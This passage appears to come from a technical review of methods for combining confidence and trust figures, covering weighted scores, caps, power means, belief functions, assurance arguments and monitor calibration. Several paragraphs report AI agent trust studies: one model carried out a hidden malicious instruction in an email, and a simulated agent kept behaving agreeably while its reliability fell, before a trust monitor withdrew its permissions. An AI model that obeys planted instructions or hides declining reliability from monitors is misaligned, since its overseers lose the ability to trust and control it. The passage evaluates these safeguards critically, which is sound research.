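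An equal-weight average still gives a lower bound on confidence in a system that needs every component. Multiplying the average doubt by the number of components gives the sum of the doubts, and confidence in the system is at least one minus that sum. With unequal weights, the manager needs the separate figures to calculate the sum.

### Stated weight and actual influence

People who publish a weighted score usually present each weight as the importance of that component. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, compare these stated weights with each component's influence on the score. They measure influence by Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, the share of the variation in the score that one component accounts for.

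A score might give half its weight to the emergency stop and half to obstacle avoidance. If, across the vehicles on the market, emergency-stop figures have a standard deviation of 0.01, obstacle-avoidance figures have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the two are uncorrelated, then obstacle avoidance accounts for 99% of the variance in the score. The emergency stop would need ten times the weight of obstacle avoidance to have equal influence.

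Correlation between components can prevent a designer from giving each one the influence they want. Say three components have equal weights and equal variances, but steering and obstacle avoidance always rise and fall together because they use the same camera, while the third is unrelated. Steering and obstacle avoidance then each have a correlation ratio of 0.8, and the third has 0.2. No choice of weights can give steering twice the influence of obstacle avoidance, because anything that predicts one predicts the other equally well.

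Paruolo and colleagues examined five published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, an indicator's stated importance was very different from its measured influence, and correlations between indicators often meant that no choice of weights could produce the importance the developers had stated. Influence here means how much an indicator separates items in a ranking. If every vehicle scores 0.99 on a component, that component has no influence on the ranking, even though each vehicle may depend on it completely.

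### Caps and vetoes

Several trust scores for AI agents published in 2026 start from a weighted average and add a rule to limit how much high scores can offset low ones. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of a recorded task, such as planning, choice of tools and resistance to attack. Security has a weight of 0.08, so with the weighted average alone, an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get 92. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 if the score for security, faithfulness to tool outputs or execution integrity is 29.9 or less.

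The cap catches the worst failures in those three aspects, but it makes the overall score drop sharply at the threshold. An agent with perfect marks elsewhere gets 94.4 overall if it scores 30 on security, but only 30 if it scores 29.9. The choice of aspects is also hard to justify. Nag and colleagues give instruction integrity one of the two largest weights because a failure there invalidates every later stage, but they leave it out of the cap, so an agent that scores zero on it can still get 85 overall. They describe the weights as defaults they have not yet calibrated.

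The group tested the score on five language models and nine tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 90 and 99 on seven tasks and was capped on the other two, for a mean of 80.6. The cap applies only within each task, so when the tasks are averaged, high scores on some can again offset low scores on others. The mean could be read as a usage-weighted average if the nine tasks occurred equally often in real work, but the group chose them to test particular weaknesses.

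In the email task, Claude Sonnet 5's label and component scores seem to contradict each other, and no rule for combining the scores could fix that. The task included a message with a hidden malicious instruction. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91, which means that none of the three capped aspects was in the critical band. But the framework also classed its behaviour as "Unsafe_Compliance", the label for an agent that understands a malicious instruction and carries it out. GPT-5 scored 30 and got the label "Safe_by_incompetence". Each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own.

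*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes an access-control system that combines a weighted average with a veto, which is stricter than a cap. AI agents decide whether a device may use a resource on a military network. Three core agents check identity, certificates and known threats, and a denial by any core agent that the system consults is final. If none of them denies the request, supporting agents also assess it, and the system averages all the trust scores, weighting each by the agent's reported confidence in its answer. It then compares the average with a threshold, such as 0.70 for a low-sensitivity zone or 0.85 for a high-sensitivity one.

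The veto stops other agents from outvoting a core agent, but supporting agents have no such protection. In one published example, four agents give a trust score of 1.0 with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. If the last agent, which checks data-access policy, gave a score of zero instead, the average would be 0.71, and the request would still pass in the low-sensitivity zone. If that agent's confidence also fell to 0.30, its warning would have so little weight that the average would rise to 0.89 and pass the stricter threshold as well.

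Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests and report 95% accuracy, with three requests wrongly allowed and five wrongly denied. The results table has 78 requests that the system should deny and 82 that it should allow, which doesn't match the 80 of each in the text. A program that applied the same policies as fixed rules made no mistakes and took less than a millisecond, while the agents took between 45 seconds and more than two minutes. Roy and colleagues argue that agents can adapt to new threats, but these requests didn't test that. All the agents use the same copy of Llama 3.1, so a core agent may well miss a threat for the same reason as the others, and three vetoes may protect the system little better than one.

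### Counting linked penalties once

A score that starts at 100 and subtracts penalties can count one fault several times. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes such a score for software tools that help run mobile networks. In its example, a faulty update makes a tool recommend antenna settings that deviate by 60% of the maximum allowed. With a weight of 0.3, this deviation subtracts 18 points. A drop in network performance then subtracts 10 points and a recorded anomaly subtracts 3, which leaves the tool at 69, below the threshold of 70 for closer monitoring.

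To avoid double counting, Sharma and colleagues group penalties that follow the same action within 60 seconds and affect the same piece of equipment. They then apply only the largest penalty in each group. If the rule linked the wrong settings to the drop in performance, the tool in the example would score 79 and remain fully trusted.

This is a reasonable way to treat two symptoms of one fault, but a drop in performance can add information by showing that the bad settings did harm. The 60-second window is based on how often networks usually report performance, and an operator can change it. With this window, an effect that appears after two minutes would count as a separate fault.

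The rule also doesn't prevent compensation. Sharma and colleagues give the example that reaching outside the permitted part of the network might lower a tool's score by 15 points, so a tool with no other penalties would still score 85. They defend the linear formula because operators can see how much each kind of evidence affects the score, adjust the weights and add new kinds of evidence without restructuring the formula. But since the weights have to sum to one, adding a source with a weight of 0.1 would reduce the others by a tenth, and the same violation would then lower the score by only 13.5 points.

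### Means that follow the weakest part

Another approach replaces the arithmetic average with one that is more sensitive to low figures. A power mean of order *p* raises each figure to the power *p*, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/*p*. Order 1 is the ordinary average, and order −1 is the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as the order approaches zero, and the lowest figure as the order approaches minus infinity.

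| Rule, with equal weights | Warehouse controllers | Four at 0.99, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.954 | 0.812 |
| Geometric mean | 0.953 | 0.626 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.953 | 0.356 |
| Power mean of order −6 | 0.950 | 0.131 |
| Lowest figure | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.788 | 0.096 |

The right-hand column shows how well a negative order exposes one very bad component. For the warehouse controllers, though, changing the order makes almost no difference, and every mean stays well above the product. A power mean can't fall below the lowest figure, so it doesn't show how small doubts add up.

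In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) use a power mean of order −6 to decide what an AI agent may do. They give each agent five layers of trust, and the bottom layer is epistemic trust, or whether the agent's statements are reliable. Before averaging, they reduce the trust in a layer if a layer it depends on is weak. They prove that the result is never more than a certain multiple of the weakest layer, which depends on the smallest weight. The multiple is 5 to the power 1/6, or about 1.31, for five equal weights, but would be 2.15 if the smallest weight were 0.01. Their system shifts weight towards layers that have recently caused harm. The other layers therefore get less weight, and the mean falls less if one of them later fails.

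The only test of this was a simulation. The simulated agent kept behaving agreeably while its epistemic reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.30, and the system withdrew a risky permission after 3.1 steps on average. This confirms that the formulas react as intended when the checks on each layer are informative. The simulation assumes that a check can reveal such an agent, but whether anyone can build one is a harder question.

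Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a weighted geometric mean for confidence. A single zero would make the mean zero, so they replace very low values with a small positive floor. The result depends heavily on the floor. If one of five equally weighted components has certainly failed and the others are perfect, a floor of 0.01 gives a mean of 0.40 and a floor of 0.001 gives 0.25. They acknowledge that the geometric mean does not solve dependence or calibration, and leave both to a later specification.

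Their rule for choosing between suppliers is stronger. It removes any supplier that breaks a hard constraint, such as a legal limit on where data may go, before ranking the rest, so a good score elsewhere can't make up for a failed constraint. In their example, the supplier with the best fit and the highest confidence is removed because it would process data in the wrong region. Somebody still has to decide which constraints are hard.

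### Reporting the separate figures

The simplest way to avoid compensation is to report the figures as a list, or vector, without combining them. Nag and colleagues publish all ten component scores next to the total, each with a separate confidence. Nipu and colleagues also use the list to make decisions. An agent gets a permission only if the power mean passes one threshold and each layer that the permission depends on passes its own threshold.

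A list keeps information that an average loses, and the manager can later apply the right structure formula to it, or a different formula for a different system claim. But the manager still has to turn the list into a decision. Setting a threshold for each entry brings back the problem of accepting claims one at a time, where every claim can pass while the doubts add up. The thresholds are also as much a matter of choice as the weights were.

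### The interval around a composite score

A composite score calculated from test data has a margin of error, which is easy to get wrong. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) studies scores that combine a model's accuracy, robustness and explainability (here, how much its predictions change when features are removed). Developers usually calculate all three metrics from the same test cases. If those cases happen to be easy, several metrics may come out too high together, so their errors are correlated. These measurement errors can be correlated even if the components' failures are independent.

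Sokolov and colleagues estimate the correlation with a paired bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the test cases, with repeats allowed, recalculate every metric on that same sample, and do this 2,000 times. They then compare the resulting interval with the one that an analyst would get by assuming independence. For a score that rises with every metric,

(true width / width under independence)² = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

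where *k* is the effective number of metrics that contribute to the uncertainty and ρ is their average correlation, weighted by those contributions.

In one example, the score for a chain of two credit-scoring models is the product of their separate scores, 0.913 × 0.906 = 0.827. Both models were tested on the same 300 cases, and their scores had a correlation of 0.712. With *k* = 2, the correct 95% interval is therefore √1.712, or 1.31, times as wide as the one that assumes independence. The correct interval runs from 0.787 to 0.867, while the one that assumes independence runs from 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. If a buyer requires a score of at least 0.79, the system passes under the narrow interval, but the correct interval extends below 0.79, so the result is inconclusive.

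The effect was smaller in a simulated chain where one check authorised an agent's action and another verified it afterwards. The combined score was 0.808, the correlation was 0.314, and assuming independence understated the width by 11.0%. Ignoring the correlations among the three metrics within each check understated the widths by more, between 11.8% and 19.9%.

Assuming independence can also make the interval too wide. When Sokolov and colleagues tested robustness on the credit data by swapping extreme values, robustness and explainability became negatively correlated. Assuming independence then made the intervals for seven of the eight composite scores too wide, by up to about 3%, and the interval for the other about 1% too narrow. In simulations where they knew the true score, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, compared with between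 94.1% and 97.1% for the paired method.

They also give a quick check for scores that combine three metrics and never fall when one of them improves. The independence interval for such a score is at most 5% too narrow if no two metrics have a correlation above 0.054. Few metrics from a shared test set are likely to meet that limit.

Scores that equal the lowest metric avoid the problem as long as one metric is clearly the lowest, because errors in the others don't affect the result. When two metrics are nearly tied for lowest, the usual methods for calculating the interval become unreliable. In one test, two standard methods gave intervals whose widths differed by 27% for one model and 23% for another, and Sokolov and colleagues warn that neither method may be valid. They recommend looking at the separate intervals for the tied metrics instead.

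## Keeping lack of evidence apart from evidence against

The interval around a composite score shows the manager roughly how much data lies behind it. The confidences on the manager's form have no such interval, so two equal figures can come from very different evidence. Suppose the steering claim gets 0.5 because two thorough studies disagree about it, and the obstacle-avoidance claim gets 0.5 because nobody has examined that controller yet. If the vehicle needs both and the claims are independent, the confidence in both together is their product, 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if both claims had strong but conflicting evidence, or if neither had any evidence at all.

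*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gives a similar pair of examples. We can be confident that the probability of a coin landing heads is ½. Someone might also assign a probability of ½ to the claim that Oswald killed Kennedy, but with little confidence in that number.

A manager who has to decide today may not care about the difference, because the chance is 0.25 either way. The difference matters more for deciding what to study next. A first round of tests could change the obstacle-avoidance figure a lot, while one more study of the steering probably won't change much.

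### Belief and plausibility

Dempster–Shafer theory, introduced by Arthur Dempster and developed by Glenn Shafer, lets an assessor leave part of their confidence uncommitted. The assessor divides a total of 1, called the mass, among sets of possibilities. For a component claim, some mass goes to "true", some to "false" and the rest to "true or false", which holds the mass that the evidence doesn't support assigning to either one alone. Belief in the claim is the mass on "true". Plausibility is one minus the mass on "false", so it also includes the undecided mass.

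| Claim | True | False | Undecided | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the vehicle needs both controllers and the evidence about them is independent, the belief that both claims hold is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the plausibility is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If either controller is enough, belief is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 and plausibility is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

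The method distinguishes the two cases that both gave a product of 0.25. If the system needs both controllers and the evidence about each is perfectly balanced, belief and plausibility are both 0.25. If nobody has examined either controller, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

The gap between belief and plausibility comes from missing evidence about each claim, whereas the Fréchet interval comes from not knowing how the claims depend on each other. A cautious manager may need to allow for both. Dropping the assumption of independence widens the range for the two controllers in the table from 0.40–0.81 to 0.30–0.90.

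### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's doctors

Dempster's rule combines two independent bodies of evidence about the same question. It pairs each set of possibilities from one source with each set from the other, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. If two sets have nothing in common, they conflict, so the rule discards their product and scales up the remaining masses so that they sum to 1.

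Suppose two reports on the steering each put 0.6 on "true" and leave 0.4 undecided. The undecided mass falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so belief in "true" rises to 0.84. Assurance 2.0 uses the same arithmetic when it multiplies the doubts for independent lines of evidence. If the second report instead puts 0.5 on "false" and leaves 0.5 undecided, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Dividing the other products by their sum, 0.70, gives about 0.43 for "true" and 0.29 each for "false" and undecided.

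In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which the rule seems to fail. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a brain tumour and gives 1% to meningitis. An equally reliable doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to meningitis. Meningitis is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, so the rule discards a conflict of 0.9999 and gives meningitis 100%.

| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Dempster's rule | Rule with 1% doubt about each doctor |
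|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.490 |
| Meningitis | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

One reply is that the answer follows from the zeros: the first doctor has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out a tumour, so if both are right, only meningitis is left. The same numbers look sensible when two friends are choosing a film and each refuses to see the other's favourite. On this view, the rule suits sources that set firm limits, but Zadeh applied it to fallible opinions.

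Another reply is to discount each source by the chance that it is unreliable and move that share of its mass to "undecided". The last column of the table shows that a 1% discount is enough to remove the strange result. A third reply is to change the rule, as Ronald Yager did, so that conflicting mass counts as undecided. This leaves 0.0001 on meningitis and 0.9999 undecided.

Discounting seems the most natural of these for engineering evidence, because any test or expert can be wrong. But even with discounting, it isn't safe to ignore conflict. If one report puts 0.99 on "true", another puts 0.99 on "false", and each leaves 0.01 undecided, Dempster's rule gives 0.497 to each answer and leaves only 0.005 undecided. The result looks like balanced evidence on a well-studied claim, but at least one of the reports must be badly misleading. The manager should look at the 0.98 of conflict that the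 rule discarded and find out what went wrong before using the result.

### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic adds a starting probability to this scheme. An opinion about a claim has four parts: belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. The first three sum to one. In *Belief Calculus* (2006), Jøsang describes the base rate as the belief someone would hold before seeing any evidence. The projected probability, which turns the opinion into a single figure, is

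P = *b* + *au*.

An assessor can calculate an opinion from *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* pieces against it. The usual formulas are belief *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). With a base rate of 0.5, the projected probability is 0.5 both with no evidence and with 50 items on each side. Eight more items in favour raise it to 0.90 in the first case but only to 0.54 in the second.

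If the evidence consists of test results, these formulas describe a success rate. After 59 passes out of 59, the projected probability, which is the chance of passing the next test, is 60/61, or 0.984. An assessor has to convert this probability before using it in a calculation about claims.

For two independent claims, the opinion that both hold is

*b* = *b*₁*b*₂ + [(1 − *a*₁)*a*₂*b*₁*u*₂ + *a*₁(1 − *a*₂)*u*₁*b*₂] / (1 − *a*₁*a*₂)

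*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *d*₁*d*₂

*u* = *u*₁*u*₂ + [(1 − *a*₂)*b*₁*u*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)*u*₁*b*₂] / (1 − *a*₁*a*₂)

*a* = *a*₁*a*₂.

When one claim has support and the other is undecided, the fractions assign part of the case to belief and the rest to uncertainty, in the proportions that make the combined projected probability equal the product of the two claims' projected probabilities.

If nothing is known about either claim, both have *u* = 1 and, say, *a* = 0.5. The combined opinion has no belief or disbelief, an uncertainty of 1 and a base rate of 0.25, so it projects to 0.25. Two claims with balanced evidence (*b* = *d* = 0.5) also project to 0.25, but their combined opinion has a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.75 and no uncertainty.

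With the steering and obstacle-avoidance masses from the earlier table and base rates of 0.5, the combined belief is 0.523, the disbelief 0.19 and the uncertainty 0.287. The projected probability is 0.595, which equals 0.85 × 0.70. Dempster–Shafer theory gave a belief of 0.40 because it counts none of the undecided mass as belief. "Belief" therefore has a slightly different meaning in each method, so the two belief figures aren't directly comparable.

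The projected probability also depends heavily on the base rate when evidence is scarce. With a base rate of 0.92, taken from the record of similar controllers, the claim that two unexamined controllers both meet their requirements projects to 0.85. That may be a fair forecast, but it isn't based on any examination of these two controllers. A default base rate of 0.5 isn't neutral either, because splitting one unexamined claim into two needed parts, each with that default, would lower its projected probability from 0.5 to 0.25 without any change in the evidence. The manager should therefore ask for the uncertainty and the base rate along with the projected probability.

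### Opinions on the links of an argument

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, published in May 2026, Benjamin Herd and colleagues apply subjective logic to whole safety arguments. They assign an opinion to each goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and an operator to each link. They use the conjunction formula when a goal needs all its subgoals, and the matching formula for "or" when any one is enough. When several sources bear on the same claim, they fuse the opinions.

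Each link also has two opinions, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if the premise is false. The first records how well the premise supports the conclusion, so doubt about the reasoning stays separate from doubt about the evidence.

Their example has three pieces of evidence and one goal that nobody has supported yet. They give each link a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise is true, and complete disbelief if the premise is false. With no evidence, the top goal has an uncertainty of 1. With perfect evidence, it has a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, and all of that uncertainty comes from the links. With mixed evidence, it has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. The inputs are illustrative, so the example shows how the calculation works but not whether its results are accurate.

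Herd and colleagues admit that the logical operators and the usual fusion operator assume independent evidence, by which they mean sources that share no information. They note that real arguments often violate this assumption, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model. Suppose two reports describe the same eight successful tests. Fusing them as independent counts the tests twice, so the uncertainty falls from 0.20 to 0.11. An averaging operator would leave it at 0.20, but to use it the assessor has to know that the reports overlap, and partial overlap is harder to handle. Herd and colleagues leave a systematic treatment to future work.

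People choosing the inputs can also easily confuse uncertainty with disbelief. Herd and colleagues recommend assuming high disbelief when little data exists about a conclusion whose premise is false. This is cautious, but it records a lack of evidence as evidence against the conclusion. When they vary their confidence in an assumption, they also label one case "Full Uncertainty" although it has a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0. This is probably a mistake, but a manager who read only the label would look for missing evidence instead of a false assumption.

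### Verbal grades and written rules

Some engineers prefer to avoid precise inputs. In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) ask why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable when 0.92 is not, and worry that people will read 0.93 as a 7% chance of system failure. Certus is a small programming language in which assessors describe their confidence with grades from "zero" to "certain".

Each grade is a fuzzy set, so a number can belong to it partly. In one example, confidences from 0.6 to 0.8 count fully as "high", and those from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.8 to 0.9 count partly. The assessor then writes rules for working out a parent claim's grade from the grades below it. Diemert and Weber apply this to part of a safety argument for adaptive cruise control. One rule limits the support that source code inspection can give a claim to "high", however good the inspection was. Under another, the top claim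 gets the grade of the branch about the system's known behaviour if the branch about unknown interactions is at least "high". Otherwise the top claim gets the lower of the two grades.

An engineer can read and dispute such rules more easily than the formula for combining two opinions. Certus also has separate entries for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and it checks that the rules treat them sensibly before it calculates anything. Although these entries keep evidence against a claim separate in the argument, the result is a single grade, so a claim can get "low" either because it has little support or because a defeater is credible.

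An assessor could define an extra grade, "unknown", that covers every value from 0 to 1 equally. Rules that compare grades by size would rank it at 0.5, the same as a "medium" grade centred there. A rule that checks whether one grade lies entirely inside another would distinguish them, because "unknown" is much wider. The assessor therefore has to choose the right comparison.

The built-in rule for merging several grades reintroduces the problem of averaging an ordinal scale. It numbers the grades from 0 to 6, averages them and rounds down, so "certain" and "zero" merge into "medium", just as two "medium" grades do. Diemert and Weber have tried Certus only on this one example, where they found the result roughly consistent with the 0.39 from an earlier Bayesian network. They say studies still need to test whether engineers can use it and whether its results are trustworthy.

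### Graydon and Holloway's tests

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined 12 proposals from 15 papers to assess whether a regulator could rely on results like these. Five proposals used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods such as Jøsang's, and one used a weighted average.

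They began with the proposers' own evidence, and only two proposals came with any empirical support. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one method's results differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on a five-point scale. When the students judged the same thing twice, their own answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps. The similarity is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same experiment to set the method's parameters and to test it. The support for the other proposal was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the survey measured their expectations rather than the method's accuracy.

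Graydon and Holloway then reproduced the published examples and varied them, looking for implausible results. Where they could, they kept the proposers' weights and rules so that nobody could blame the results on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine of the 12 proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

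Six proposals let good evidence for some claims mask missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. Three gave very different answers when an analyst merely divided the hazards differently. One method, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, had both flaws. Graydon and Holloway extended its example to 21 hazards and made the evidence about one of them very bad (0.05 sufficient, 0.90 insufficient and 0.05 uncertain). They then described 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it.

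| Argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, reasonable evidence for all | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 21 hazards, very bad evidence for one | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Same system, with 19 hazards merged into one | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.868 |

The method accepts the second argument and rejects the third. The last row also wrongly shows contrary evidence as missing evidence. The bad hazard has strong evidence against it, but the overall result shows almost no insufficiency and a great deal of uncertainty. Keeping the numbers separate throughout a calculation therefore does not guarantee that they keep their meaning.

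Other counterexamples depended on the design of a particular method. One method included the question of whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled a list of hazards, so a record showing that they were hopelessly incompetent would count as a confident yes. A Bayesian network separated the frequency of failures from their severity before combining the two, so it couldn't distinguish a system whose frequent failures were trivial from one whose frequent failures were catastrophic, although the figures imply that the risks differ by a factor of about a million. In another network's original example, confidence was 85% that the list of hazards was complete and 89.5% that the system was safe. Lowering the first figure to 0.1% lowered the second only to 86.4%.

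Graydon and Holloway also doubted that anyone had trustworthy inputs for these methods, or the time to supply them all. One method needed nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities for each step of an argument, and an argument might have thousands of steps. Few proposals included guidance on what to decide from a result, so a reader couldn't tell whether 80% confidence was enough.

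They concluded that, without strong and direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, nobody should rely on these methods to decide which critical systems to put into service. They didn't claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong. Their counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use or whether unaided experts would do better. They accepted that an imperfect method might still beat the alternatives, but wanted its proposers to show this with experiments or historical studies.

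### Replies from those who still quantify

Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method for Assurance 2.0 avoids these counterexamples. Their main reply is that assessors should check the logic and resolve the defeaters before they calculate anything. A claim with very bad evidence would fail the logical check, and the argument would go back for correction before averaging could hide the bad evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reject Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic for this purpose because they think such methods are meant to assess soundness, objections and strength all at once.

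This handles the extreme cases well, but it is weaker where a claim only just passes the check. If 19 equally weighted claims have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.80, the average is still 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one claim among many. They suggest using the product or the sum of doubts as an extra check, since both react strongly to a weak claim.

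They call the objection about dividing hazards contrived. In their example, two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and replacing the first with ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They reply that dividing a test campaign into ten leaves each smaller campaign justifying less confidence, so the average won't change wildly. This reply holds when the evidence is divided, but not when one proof covers a hazard that an analyst then describes as ten. If the original claim implies each of the ten, confidence in each should be at least as high as before. A better remedy is to give the ten claims together the same weight as the original, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

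For the list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 90% confidence in the other claims by the confidence that the list is complete. The result is 76.5% if confidence in the list is 85%, and would be 0.09% if it were 0.1%, although they would reject such an argument before calculating. The low figure is a reasonable measure of confidence in the argument, but using it as the probability that the system is safe would treat an incomplete list as proof of danger. An assessor who distrusts the list has lost a reason to think the system safe, without gaining any evidence that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for risk that would keep lack of evidence apart from evidence against safety, because it adds a separate estimate for the case where the argument is wrong, much as Ord and colleagues do.

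They also cite a study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber in which practitioners doubted that quantitative methods produce trustworthy results. They hope that simpler calculations and a supporting role for the numbers will reassure these practitioners. But answering the counterexamples doesn't supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Graydon and Holloway proposed checking whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, and whether different acceptable arguments for the same system do too. Agreement would not be enough, since a method that always reported "medium" would pass both checks. They also proposed comparing confidence figures with later accidents and incidents, which is difficult because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

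## Checking the combined figure against outcomes

Graydon and Holloway asked for a comparison with later outcomes. This is easier for a run-time monitor, which produces new figures on every run, and a simulator can supply thousands of runs, including some that end badly. Ruchkin's group made this comparison in its confidence-composition study. The conference version, Ruchkin et al. (2022), describes tests on a simulated mountain car and an underwater vehicle.

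### From assumptions to one figure

The method has three steps. First, engineers verify the system and write a logical formula for the assumptions that the proof needs. Next, they build a monitor for each assumption to estimate, as the system runs, the probability that the assumption holds. Finally, they combine the monitors' estimates in a way that suits the formula.

In their earlier position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions for the underwater vehicle:

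- A1: the vehicle is in a state that the verification covered.
- A2: it moves as the model predicts.
- A3: the measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a fixed error.
- A4: so are the measured distance and heading to the pipeline.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: it reports no obstacles that don't exist.

Requiring all six assumptions at once would make the figure lower than necessary. If the detector reports an obstacle, the vehicle doesn't need A5. If it reports none, the vehicle doesn't need A3 or A6. The formula should therefore be A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5 when there is no report and A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6 when there is one. If the assumptions are independent and at 0.95 each, the product is 0.735 for all six but 0.815 for the four needed when there is no report.

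The formula printed in the position paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's explanation and is probably a mistake. In a working monitor the mistake would be serious, because the system would ignore the chance of a missed obstacle exactly when the detector reported nothing.

A monitor can't check most of these assumptions directly, since the vehicle has only the measured distance to an obstacle, not the true one. For the vehicle's movement, the group planned to test statistically whether the vehicle's responses to commands fit the model. For perception, it planned to use the neural network's calibrated confidence. Assumptions about the same component are almost always correlated, so the group recommends using one probabilistic model to monitor them together.

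A monitor can check an assumption only if someone has written it down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified, and that assumptions about neural networks were rarely explicit. The survey excluded work on security and human-machine interaction, so it doesn't show whether those fields do better.

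*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, could help draft monitoring rules from requirements and verification results. Engineers would still have to check that each drafted rule matched the assumption in the proof.

### Measuring calibration error

An analyst can test a monitor by sorting its figures into bins and comparing the average figure in each bin with how often the outcome was good. Suppose the warehouse manager has 1,000 figures for the claim that the vehicle will stay safe for the next minute.

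| Average figure in bin | Number of figures | Share that were safe | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.97 | 0.02 too low |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.65 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.40 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 too low |

The expected calibration error is the average size of the error, with each bin weighted by the number of figures in it:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.062.

The maximum calibration error is the largest error in any bin, here 0.20. A conservative calibration error counts only the bins where the figure was too high, because those are the dangerous ones. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) uses an averaged version, which here is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03.

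A low calibration error doesn't make a monitor useful. If 90% of all minutes are safe, a monitor that always reports 0.9 has no calibration error, but it never warns anyone. Analysts therefore also use measures that improve when a monitor distinguishes safe minutes from unsafe ones. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported figure and the outcome, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The constant 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, and a perfect forecaster has a score of 0.

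### Platt scaling

Raw monitor outputs are seldom calibrated, so the analyst has to correct them before combining them. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*))),

where *s* is the raw score and *a* and *b* are the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. If the score is in log-odds, *a* stretches or shrinks the monitor's claims and *b* shifts them all up or down. For an overconfident monitor, the fit might give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. A raw 0.90, or odds of 9, would then become 0.75, or odds of 3, and a raw 0.99 would become 0.91.

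Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it needs little data. But it can't fix a monitor that gives high scores to the wrong cases, because for any positive *a* the corrected figures stay in the same order as the raw ones.

The analyst can also make the correction cautious, for example by counting every violated assumption twice during the fit. This roughly halves the odds, so a figure that would have been 0.75 becomes 0.60. With cautious calibration, the analyst accepts figures that are too low in order to avoid ones that are too high, rather than aiming to match the frequencies as in neutral calibration.

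### What the theorems guarantee

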